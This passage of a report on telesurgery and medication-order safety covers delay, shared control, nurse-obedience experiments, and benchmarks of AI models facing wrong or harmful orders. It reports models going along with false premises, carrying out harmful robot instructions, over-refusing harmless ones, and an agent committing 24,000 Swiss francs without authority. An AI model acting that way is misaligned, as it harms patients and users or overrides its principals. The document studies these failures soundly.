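| Chinese randomised trial | 20.1–47.5 ms | 0.8–1.9 mm | 0.2–0.6 mm |
| New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | 155 ms | 6.2 mm | 1.9 mm |
| Kidney operations in China, reported in 2023 | 176 ms | 7.0 mm | 2.1 mm |
| The example above | 250 ms | 10 mm | 3 mm |
| Upper limit suggested after operations on animals | 320 ms | 12.8 mm | 3.8 mm |

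The figures for the randomised trial may be too low for this purpose. Particle.news gives them as round-trip delays, but the researchers recorded the display delay separately, so the surgeons may have waited somewhat longer for the picture.

Distance explains little of the delay. In the kidney operations listed in *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, the typical distance between surgeon and patient was 187 km. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 2 ms. Most of the remaining 174 ms must have come from the network equipment, the video processing and the robot. The same review lists a series of adrenal operations over a similar distance with a delay of only 31.5 ms, although the researchers may have measured different parts of the system.

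There is no agreed point at which delay becomes unsafe. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which surgeons adapted to a 150 ms delay with little conscious effort but had to slow down deliberately above 175–200 ms. Other studies found that delays as short as 50 ms worsened performance. Differences between tasks probably explain some of the disagreement, since 2 mm of instrument movement that the surgeon can't yet see matters more beside an artery than in open space.

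Lim and colleagues also tested how much to scale movements. Ten people with no experience of telesurgery used a computer mouse to hit targets on a screen, with six scales and delays of up to 750 ms. Scales of 0.4 or less reduced errors whenever there was a delay. The lowest scales also slowed people down, except at the longest delay, where they already spent a lot of time overshooting and correcting. The best scale varied from person to person, so software that imposed one setting on every surgeon would suit some badly.

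### Lost data

Networks also lose data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) reports an experiment with a surgical simulator that sent about 1,000 movement commands a second. Fifteen engineering students moved pegs across a board while the researchers delayed commands by an average of up to 500 ms, dropped up to half of them, or cut the connection for up to three seconds at a time. A poor connection affected some movements more than others.

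The average rate of lost commands can hide the danger because it doesn't show whether the losses are spread out or consecutive. Over 100 seconds, a loss of 1% could mean ten missing commands every second. If each command gives a small change in position, a 40 mm movement would be about 0.4 mm short. The same 1% could instead be a single second with no commands, during which the surgeon's hand might travel 40 mm while the instrument stays still. Zhang and colleagues note that severe losses in wireless networks tend to come in bursts.

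The researchers disrupted only the commands, which gave the students an advantage over a real surgeon, because a bad connection can also damage the video. Zhang and colleagues cite a test over 2,000 km in which losses of 3–7% corrupted video frames and distracted the operators.

### Shared control

Software can also add movements of its own. In a simple form of shared control, the instrument's velocity u is a weighted average:

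u = (1 − a)·h + a·s

Here h is the surgeon's command, s is the software's command, and a is the software's weight, from 0 to 1. If the surgeon pushes towards an artery at 10 mm per second, the software commands a stop (0 mm per second) and its weight is 0.7, the instrument moves at:

u = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 mm/s

It is hard to say whose movement that is, because the surgeon started it and chose its direction, but the software slowed it by 70%. Responsibility depends on whether the movement itself or its slowness harmed the patient. If the instrument cuts the artery, the surgeon's command caused the cut and the software failed to prevent it. If the surgeon was hurrying to close a bleeding vessel and the instrument arrived too late, the software caused the injury by slowing the movement.

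Motion scaling of 0.3 would also have produced 3 mm per second, but a fixed scale applies to every movement, so the surgeon can learn to allow for it. Shared control is less predictable. If the software commanded a retreat at 10 mm per second instead of a stop, the result would be 3 − 7 = −4 mm per second. The instrument would back away while the surgeon pushed forward, which clearly departs from the surgeon's instruction.

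A change in the weight can be dangerous too. If the software is commanding a stop with a weight of 0.7, a surgeon who wants the instrument to move at 10 mm per second has to command 33 mm per second. If the weight then suddenly fell to zero, the instrument would speed up to 33 mm per second. With a delay of 250 ms, it would travel about 8 mm before the surgeon saw the change.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, tried to avoid abrupt changes of this kind. In work done at Amazon, they had volunteers use a joystick to guide a research robot arm that picked objects out of a container. The software follows the operator's gaze and joystick to estimate which of six objects the operator wants, and it takes more control as it becomes more confident. If it gave one object a probability of 90% and each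 of the others 2%, its weight would be about 0.73. (The controller plans a path instead of averaging two speeds, but the weight has a similar effect.)

Twenty volunteers took at least 61% less time to retrieve objects and gave at least 60% less input than with two earlier methods, yet they still reported a strong sense of control. A surgeon's sincere belief in having made a movement would therefore be weak evidence that the surgeon, rather than the system, made it.

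Surgery would also be harder for the software than picking objects from a container. A vessel that suddenly starts bleeding may not be on its list of possible goals, so the software could, with high confidence, guide the surgeon towards the wrong place. Lim and colleagues think methods that depend on an accurate model of the surroundings are unsuitable for surgery, where tissue responds unpredictably.

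| System | Where people have used it |
|---|---|
| Video rounds and live vital signs | Routine intensive care |
| Remote robotic surgery with a local team | Trials and individual operations on patients |
| Motion scaling matched to the delay and the user | Laboratory tests with a mouse and a research robot |
| Shared control based on the operator's intentions | Laboratory tests with a research robot arm picking up objects |

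If shared control reaches patients, a video of the operation won't be enough to explain an injury, because it would show only how the instrument moved. Investigators would also need a record of the surgeon's command, the software's command and the weight given to each at every moment, along with the delayed image the surgeon saw.

### When the local team takes over

*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* describes an early trial with 18 patients. A second console at the patient's hospital allowed a local surgeon to take control of the robot immediately if anything malfunctioned.

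A connection that gets gradually worse is harder to judge than one that fails completely. A hospital could agree on limits before the operation, using published research as a starting point. For example, the surgeon might slow down and reduce the scale of the instruments' movements at 200 ms of delay and hand over at 300 ms, with lower limits for work near a major vessel. A frozen picture can look just like a still one, so the remote surgeon may be the last to notice a problem. The local surgeon should therefore be able to take over without the remote surgeon's permission.

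According to Zhang and colleagues, telesurgical systems typically halt the robot when communication fails completely. Holding a prescription usually leaves the patient as they were, but a patient in the middle of an operation may already be in a condition that can't continue for long.

For example, a surgeon removing a kidney tumour often clamps the artery to the kidney to limit bleeding, and usually tries to release the clamp within about 25 to 30 minutes because the kidney has no blood supply until then. Suppose the connection fails after 22 minutes. A local surgeon who is already at the second console can carry on within seconds. If it takes ten minutes to find a local surgeon, the kidney will have gone 32 minutes without blood, even though the robot stopped as designed.

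The safest way to stop also depends on what each instrument is doing. An instrument pinching a bleeding vessel should keep its grip, while one pulling on tissue should probably relax. A single emergency stop can do both only if the software can detect what each instrument is doing.

Restarting also has risks. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, delayed commands wait in a queue, and the robot executes them in the order they arrive. That works for a short delay, but after a long interruption, a robot working through such a queue would carry out movements the surgeon had made while looking at an outdated image. It would be safer to discard those commands and have the surgeon check the current view before reconnecting the controls.

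These precautions limit where telesurgery can help. According to *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, its main promise is to bring expert surgery to places with too few trained surgeons. Those places are the least likely to have a second expert waiting at a console. Jacobs discusses a recent operation by a surgeon in London on a patient in Gibraltar, and asks how a team should manage complications from such a distance. Someone in the room must at least be able to remove the instruments, control bleeding and release a clamp, though the local surgeon may not need to be able to finish the robotic operation.

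## How often people and AI models notice a wrong instruction and object

To protect a patient from a wrong instruction, an intermediary has to notice the error, tell someone about it and not carry out the instruction. It can do one of these without the others. In Pablo Garcia's case, the nurse noticed the large dose but didn't ask a colleague about it, and the software displayed warnings but let the order through.

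### Nurses who received an overdose order by telephone

The best-known experiment on whether people object to a wrong instruction dates from 1966. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how the psychiatrist Charles Hofling's team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. The caller introduced himself as Dr Smith, whom none of them had met. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg, though the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form in about ten minutes. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving drugs on a telephone order, and Astroten wasn't on the ward's stock list. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient took one.

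Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to follow the order. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. A clearer label might have helped the nurses who hadn't noticed, but would have done little for those who had seen the limit and trusted the doctor. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused.

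Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 with 18 hospital nurses. Their caller used the name of a real physician and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

Both samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Hofling's result is compatible with a true obedience rate of about 77% or more, while Rank and Jacobson's is compatible with a rate of about 35% or less.

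The familiar drug probably made the error easier to notice, since a nurse who has often given Valium knows the usual dose without reading the label. Colleagues probably made it easier to object, because they could offer a second opinion and some support for refusing. The physician's name made the call more credible, which should have increased obedience, but it may also have let nurses judge whether the order was out of character. Attitudes to doctors could also have changed in 11 years. Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, so we can't tell from their study which of them mattered.

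More recent simulations fall between the two results. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), 48 hospital teams treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and gave an incorrect order. According to Simply Psychology, 24 of the teams followed it, and teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

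In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight challenged the anaesthetist directly and 21 did not. The researchers tested whether a heavier mental load would make the students more obedient, and found that those under the heavier load spoke up more often.

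In Hofling's experiment, 5% of nurses resisted the overdose order, compared with 89% in Rank and Jacobson's. Both situations occur in real hospitals, so there is no single human baseline to compare an AI model with.

### Models that go along with a false premise

Language models also tend to defer. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers. This rewards helpfulness, but it can also lead to what researchers call sycophancy, where a model is so agreeable that it goes along with a user's mistake.

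*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five AI models would object to requests that treated the brand and generic names of the same drug as different drugs. The paper's example is a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. In earlier tests, the same models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, each about a different drug, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B rejected the most, but still only 21.

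The models rejected many more requests when the researchers changed the prompt. When it said that they could reject a request, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 and GPT-4o rejected 31. When it also reminded them to recall the relevant facts about the drugs, both rejected 47 and correctly explained why. Llama3-8B also began to reject most requests, but without giving the right reason. A refusal without the right reason might protect a patient once, but the doctor would not learn from it what to correct.

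Chen and colleagues acknowledge that writing the reminder requires knowing in advance which fact will expose the error. A pharmacy therefore can't write one for a mistake that nobody has made yet.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, made two models much more likely to reject illogical requests. After training on 300 such requests, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 requests in a new test about cancer drugs, up from 12, and Llama3-8B rejected 99, up from 30. But GPT-4o-mini also refused five of 20 valid requests, and Llama3-8B refused eight. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. The rates are uncertain with only 20 requests, but a pharmacy that questioned a quarter of its correct prescriptions would soon fall behind.

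AI models can also elaborate on false details in a case without being asked to defend them. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of their answers on average. A prompt designed to prevent this reduced the figure to 44%. GPT-4o performed best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23% with the prompt. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect.

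### Finding the error in a medical note

Those experiments measured whether a model went along with something false. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked models directly whether a clinical note contained an error. The notes came in pairs that differed by one sentence. One note might name the correct bacterium as the cause of an infection, and the other the wrong one. The model saw each note separately and scored a point only if it flagged the note with the error and cleared the correct one.

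The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers, on pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of the pairs. Thirteen of the models averaged less than that, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, scored 28%.

A model can do worse than a coin by giving nearly every note the same answer. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the wrong notes, which sounds excellent, but it also flagged 93% of the right ones and got both notes right in fewer than 5% of pairs. A common measure called F1 can hide this. It combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of flags that are justified (precision):

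F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If half the notes are wrong and a model flags every note, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. On one of the English test sets, the three models with the highest F1 scores were the three worst at telling the paired notes apart.

The models could often find where an error was likely but couldn't judge whether there was one. In the English pairs where a model flagged both notes, it pointed to the false sentence in the wrong note about 70% of the time. In 38% of those pairs, it also called the corresponding sentence in the correct note an error.

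Zhang and Beheshti told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. That raised some scores and lowered others, and at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25%. On an English set, GPT-5 mini, a small proprietary model from August 2025, got both notes right in 42% of pairs, compared with 24% for the best open-weight model. Larger and newer models may well do better still.

Other prompting methods look more promising. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 often "corrected" sentences that were already right. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms modestly, while retrieving suitable examples for each case reduced them substantially. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes using software to search for better prompts for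 GPT-5 and Qwen3, which produced the best results published up to then on one of the standard tests.

### Medication reviews on real patient records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then reviewed its answers and judged that 206 of the patients needed some change.

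| Result for the 206 patients who needed a change | Patients |
|---|---|
| Model flagged a problem | 206 |
| Model identified all the problems correctly | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 |

The model flagged every patient who needed a change, but it got both the problems and the remedy fully right for only about a third of them. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no change, a false-alarm rate of 17%.

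Wrong facts about drugs accounted for only 25 of the 178 failures the researchers identified. More often, the model applied a correct rule without regard to the circumstances. One woman took the blood-pressure drug ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model treated the 1.25 mg prescription as a duplicate and advised stopping it. A system able to act on that advice would have cut her correct dose by a third.

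The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would cause at most mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. One failure, advice to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm.

These results may overstate the model's performance, because the clinician saw its answers before making a judgment. Its answers also varied from run to run. When the model had cleared a patient the first time, it did so again on only 63% of repeat runs, so a hospital that ran the check every month could see many more false alarms than the 17% suggests.

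### Robots that receive harmful instructions

When a model controls equipment, the most important question is whether it carries out the instruction. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated care robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time. Some were plainly abusive, such as pushing a patient out of bed, and others resembled ordinary mistakes, such as giving one patient the medicine labelled for another. The model could refuse or send the robot a plan of action, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

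On average, the models broke them in 54.4% of cases, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Newer and larger models had lower rates, which suggests the average will keep falling. Extra training on medical material made no consistent difference, lowering the rate in seven of 14 comparisons.

Most families of models refused instructions to steal or destroy things more reliably than instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings. That is discouraging because a doctor's mistaken order will usually look like a routine adjustment. But some of the failures are debatable. One supposedly harmful instruction was to immediately increase the oxygen from a life-support machine, which could be right if it came from the patient's doctor. The models weren't told who was giving the order, so they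 had no good way to tell whether it was harmful.

Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote all 270 instructions to make them harmless. The models refused 11.9% of these on average. Within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that broke the ethical principles least often tended to refuse harmless instructions most often. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, refused about a third of them.

To reduce violations, the researchers prompted the 17 models with the worst results with reminders to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%, which would make the robot useless.

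### Why most flags can be wrong

An accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if wrong orders are rare. Suppose a hospital's system checks 10,000 orders, of which 1% are wrong. If it catches 90% of the wrong orders and flags 5% of the right ones, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Wrong orders | Right orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
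| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 (about 15%) are justified. The pharmacist who handles them will see more than five false alarms for each real error, and people who see that many soon dismiss them, as doctors do with pharmacy alerts. If the pharmacist dismissed three-quarters of the flags at random, the hospital would stop about 22 of the 100 wrong orders instead of 90. A good pharmacist would do better than random, but would have to spend time on each flag to do so.

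Catching every wrong order would barely increase the share of flags that are justified, to 17% (100 of 595). Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more, because almost half the flags (90 of 189) would then be justified.

The share of orders that are wrong matters just as much. In the NHS study, nearly 95% of the flagged patients had a problem, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a sample in which problems were common. If a system with the same error rates checked the hospital's 10,000 orders, it would flag 100 orders correctly and about 1,670 wrongly, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be justified.

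A true alarm may also concern a trivial mistake. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* cites an estimate that England has 237 million medication errors a year, of which 66 million could matter clinically. If the same proportion held here, about 25 of the 90 true alarms would concern an error that could affect the patient.

### From written cases to the bedside

Hofling's team also described the Astroten call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough, because most of the 33 were students and nobody was hurrying them on the telephone, but it is a good reason to distrust written answers about how someone would behave. Similarly, the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment could match the drug names when asked but still wrote as if the names belonged to different drugs.

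A wrong instruction is usually easier to detect in a written test than in practice, because the test note contains the evidence that something is wrong. At the bedside, that evidence may be missing, as with the metformin patient whose kidney result never reached the AI. Even in the NHS study, which used real records, the model received only coded entries and none of the doctors' written notes.

Some tests are harder than real practice, or at least unlike it. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies the study by Omar and colleagues as unlike real practice because the researchers misled the models on purpose. Few doctors will invent a disease, but a mistyped result or an entry in the wrong patient's chart can put a false detail into a real case.

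The robot experiment has a similar limitation. A doctor who gives a wrong instruction nearly always means well, and a model that can recognise malice may still not question an honest mistake. The researchers also looked only at plans and didn't use a physical robot. Nakao and Takemoto therefore treat their figures as a comparison between models and warn that even the best results don't show that a model is safe to use with patients on its own.

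Results from working clinics are scarce, but one large trial is encouraging. Normand and colleagues cite a study by Korom and colleagues of 15 Nairobi clinics, where a system based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' work through the electronic record. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers found no case in which the system's advice caused harm, though patients' reports of how they felt did not differ significantly between the two groups. The clinicians made every decision themselves and could ignore false alarms, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the software could block an order.

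## What the system should do when an instruction looks wrong

Software that only advises a clinician, like the system in the Nairobi clinics, can flag a possible error and leave the decision to the clinician. A pump or pharmacy system that carries out orders also has to handle the order somehow until the question is resolved, and delaying it can harm the patient too.

### Seven possible responses

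The pump beside the man with bleeding in the brain has an order to start nicardipine and a reading of 96, already below the neurologist's target of 100 to 120. These are its options, from the least independent to the most:

| Response | What the pump does | What makes this safe |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out | Starts the drip | The order is very likely right, or a mistake would do little harm |
| Carry out and flag | Starts the drip and alerts the neurologist | Someone reads the alert in time to reverse the effect |
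| Ask | Sends the neurologist the new reading and waits briefly | The neurologist can reply before the delay does harm |
| Hold | Keeps the drip off until someone confirms or changes the order | The patient can manage without the drug for now, and the hold has a deadline |
| Escalate | Sends the question to another doctor | That doctor has the same facts and the authority to change the order |
| Refuse | Rejects the order and gives the reason | Someone else can still treat the patient |
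| Act on its own alternative | Starts the drip at a lower rate | The software's judgment is reliable for this decision, and staff can undo the result |

An alert sent after a drip starts is useful if a nurse can stop the drip within a minute or two, but an alert sent after Pablo Garcia had swallowed his tablets would have done little to help him.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible refusal needs reasons and, in many cases, a way for a person to override it. The reasons should match the kind of refusal. A machine that can't do the task should report what it tried and what happened, while one that refuses on safety grounds should supply a safety analysis. Anyone who overrides the refusal should have to show their authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

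Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override a refusal meant to protect the users themselves, but not one meant to protect bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. That distinction is awkward to apply in medicine. In their example of protecting the user, a robot refuses a risky surgical approach that the surgeon considers necessary, but the person at risk is the patient. If the patient counted as a bystander, the surgeon could never override the robot, which would rule out a lot of legitimate surgery. A hospital would do better to let the doctor override the system's ordinary risk judgments after reading its reason, and to keep hard stops for orders that are almost never right.

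Refusing and holding can also leave a patient stuck. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a person who proposes actions and an assistant that can obey or block each one. Only the assistant can tell which actions are harmful. It gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses a point for blocking a harmless one. If a safe route to the goal exists, the assistant does best by blocking only harmful actions, and the pair reach the goal. If there is no safe route, the assistant can keep blocking harmful actions forever, gaining a point each time, while the person never reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap.

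A prescription renewal system might reject every metformin request that lacked a recent kidney test, yet have no way to arrange the test. Each rejection would look safe, but the patient would eventually run out of tablets. A hospital that scored the system only on the wrong orders it stopped would reward these rejections.

In the model, blocking an action leaves everything as it was, but Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings change. The condition of a patient with bleeding in the brain changes during a hold, so a hold needs a time limit and a named person who receives the question when the limit passes.

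### Comparing the responses by expected loss

The expected loss of a response is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let p be the chance that the order is wrong, and suppose the costs, which are invented, are as follows:

- Carrying out a right order costs nothing, and carrying out a wrong one costs 1,000.
- Asking costs a delay, d, and leaves 10% of wrong orders uncorrected, perhaps because the professional misreads the question.
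- Holding costs 350 whether the order was right or wrong, because the patient goes without treatment either way.
- The system's own alternative costs 400 if the order was right and 300 if it was wrong. It is a guess at the right treatment, so it does some harm even when the order was wrong.

| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Carry out | 1,000p |
| Ask | d + 100p |
| Hold | 350 |
| Own alternative | 400(1 − p) + 300p = 400 − 100p |

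If d is the harm from the delay and p is the chance of an error, asking is better than carrying out the order when d + 100p is less than 1,000p, that is, when p is greater than d ÷ 900. If the neurologist answers quickly and d is only 5, asking is better once p exceeds 0.56%. If d is 200, p has to exceed 22%.

At either delay, the system's own alternative is never better than asking. When d is 200, the alternative would be better only if 400 − 100p were less than 200 + 100p, which would require p to be greater than 1. Holding without asking is also worse than asking, since asking costs at most 300. The alternative can be better than asking only if the delay costs more than 200.

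The comparison changes if nobody can be reached:

| Chance that the order is wrong | Carry out | Hold | Own alternative | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 350 | 380 | Carry out |
| 40% | 400 | 350 | 360 | Hold |
| 60% | 600 | 350 | 340 | Own alternative |

The exact boundaries are the values of p at which two options have the same loss. Carrying out the order and holding have the same loss when 1,000p = 350, so p = 35%. Holding and using the alternative have the same loss when 350 = 400 − 100p, so p = 50%. The system should therefore carry out the order when p is below 35%, hold from 35% to 50%, and use its alternative above 50%.

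These results suggest that an alarm can be reason enough to question an instruction but not to hold it. In the example of a hospital that checks 10,000 orders, about 15% of the alarms were correct. At that rate, asking would have an expected loss of 20, with the delay counted as a loss of 5, compared with 150 for carrying out the order. If nobody could answer, carrying out the order would still be better than holding it, with an expected loss of 150 rather than 350.

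The harm from holding an order varies greatly between treatments. If the harm from a day's wait for a metformin renewal is 20 instead of 350, holding is better than carrying out the order once p exceeds 2%. Holding could therefore be right for a renewal and wrong for an emergency drug, even if the two orders are equally likely to be mistaken.

Escalation works like asking, but the delay and the chance of correcting the error differ. Suppose waiting for a second doctor's answer causes a loss of 100 and leaves 20% of wrong orders uncorrected, perhaps because that doctor doesn't know the patient. The expected loss is then 100 + 200p. This is lower than the loss from carrying out the order once p exceeds 12.5%, and lower than the loss from holding at any value of p. It is also lower than the loss from the alternative, except when the order is certainly wrong and the two are equal. With these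 numbers, a hospital would gain more from having a second doctor on call than from giving the pump more freedom.

The arithmetic treats each question as separate, which would be a problem on a real ward. If 1% of orders are wrong and a question adds only 5 to the loss, then by the formula, every order should be questioned. Doctors would soon stop reading the questions. If they let three-quarters of the wrong orders through, the loss from asking becomes 5 + 750p. Asking is then worthwhile only when more than 2% of orders are wrong, so at 1%, questioning every order would do more harm than good.

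The more serious weakness is that the system has to estimate p. Suppose it puts the chance of an error at 60% when the true figure is 30%, and it can't reach anyone. It chooses its alternative, which appears to have an expected loss of 340. The real expected loss is 400 − 30 = 370, while the expected loss from carrying out the order would have been 300.

Acting on the 60% estimate would save only 10 compared with holding if the estimate is correct, but would waste 70 compared with following the order if it is mistaken. Before letting software act on its own alternative, a hospital would need evidence that about 60% of the orders the software rates as 60% likely to be wrong are in fact wrong. That evidence may be hard to produce, because many of the models tested by researchers couldn't reliably tell a note with an error from a correct one.

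### How agency law reads an instruction

People have long had to act for someone who is absent and whose instructions no longer fit the situation. The law of agency covers relationships in which a principal authorises an agent to act on the principal's behalf. Its main US summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which often guides courts although it isn't a statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) includes several of the relevant rules.

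Software can't be an agent in this legal sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Restatement requires an agent to be a person or body capable of holding rights and obligations. Kolt nevertheless applies the rules to AI systems as a guide to how they should behave, because their instructions can also be incomplete.

Purpose is part of an instruction's meaning. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), gives an agent authority to do what the principal stated or implied, along with whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone asked to drive a parcel across the country may therefore buy petrol. But a general purpose doesn't authorise every act that comes up along the way. Open Casebook describes a 2018 case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and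 the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

An AI system can make a similar mistake. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Sponsorship may have been a way to get him to Davos, but he had never agreed to pay for it.

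Section 2.02 also covers how an agent should resolve doubts about wording. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent should read the words as a reasonable person would, given the circumstances the agent has notice of. In Garcia's case, the pharmacist had asked the resident for a dose of 160 mg, so when the screen showed 160 mg per kilogram, he had good reason to think she meant 160 mg. The neurologist who ordered nicardipine wanted the pressure between 100 and 120, so it would be unreasonable to read the order as an instruction to lower it from 96.

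**Changed circumstances** end an agent's authority under section 3.09 when the agent should reasonably conclude from them that the principal would no longer agree to the action. By analogy, the new reading ends the pump's authority to start the drip. It doesn't authorize the pump to give something else, and section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within its authority. The pump should therefore hold the drip and ask for a new order.

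*The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014) treats instructions as central to the principal's control. Kolt, who draws on this work, says agents must sometimes seek clarification, although asking too often can defeat the purpose of delegating. Deborah DeMott, who prepared the Restatement as its reporter, also points out that a principal may leave an instruction vague on purpose because the agent will be better placed to decide later. An order to keep blood pressure within a range deliberately leaves the individual adjustments open, so a pump that requested confirmation of every adjustment would defeat its purpose.

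The agent's duty to pass on facts applies even when the instruction seems clear. Kolt quotes section 8.11, which requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to have or that are material to the agent's duties. Kolt observes that it is unclear what an AI model "knows" or "should know", but a hospital can avoid much of that difficulty by requiring a pump to report any reading outside the range assumed in the order.

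Some states also have a statute on when an agent may disobey instructions. In California, an agent may do so when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there isn't time to communicate with the principal. Justia's *CA Civ Code § 2320* (2011) dates the provision to 1872, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lists it as current in January 2026. The North Dakota Legislature's *Principal and Agent Relation* contains the same rule and also requires agents to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed.

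The two conditions resemble the result of the expected-loss comparison, in which the system's own alternative was best only if nobody could be reached and the order was probably wrong. But "clearly" is a higher standard than 50%, which makes sense when the probability estimate may be wrong. These are general rules about agents, and they wouldn't allow a nurse or a pump to prescribe a different drug.

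Agency law helps less once the neurologist has seen the new reading and still wants to go ahead. An agent must be loyal to the principal and follow lawful instructions. If the neurologist is the principal, those duties favour starting the drip, but the patient will suffer if the neurologist is wrong. A medical system therefore needs a way to protect the patient that doesn't depend on the principal's consent, such as escalating to a second doctor.

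### The case for deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known formal argument for deference. In the game, a robot is meant to do what is best for a person but has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for them to let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose the planned action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points for the person and a 40% chance of losing 10. The robot's choices have these average results:

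- Acting at once gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off gains 0.
- Waiting gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person always judges correctly, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot gains from leaving the decision to the person because the person's choice gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any rational person, as long as the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

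Waiting helps less when the person makes mistakes. If the person in this example makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting gains 4, twice as much as acting at once. At 40%, the advantage disappears. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, waiting helps only when the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

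In the pump case, the system plans to depart from the neurologist's order. The relevant error rate is how often neurologists choose wrongly after learning that the pressure is 96. That should happen much less often than signing an order based on old readings. A mistaken order is therefore weak evidence that the doctor would answer wrongly if asked about it.

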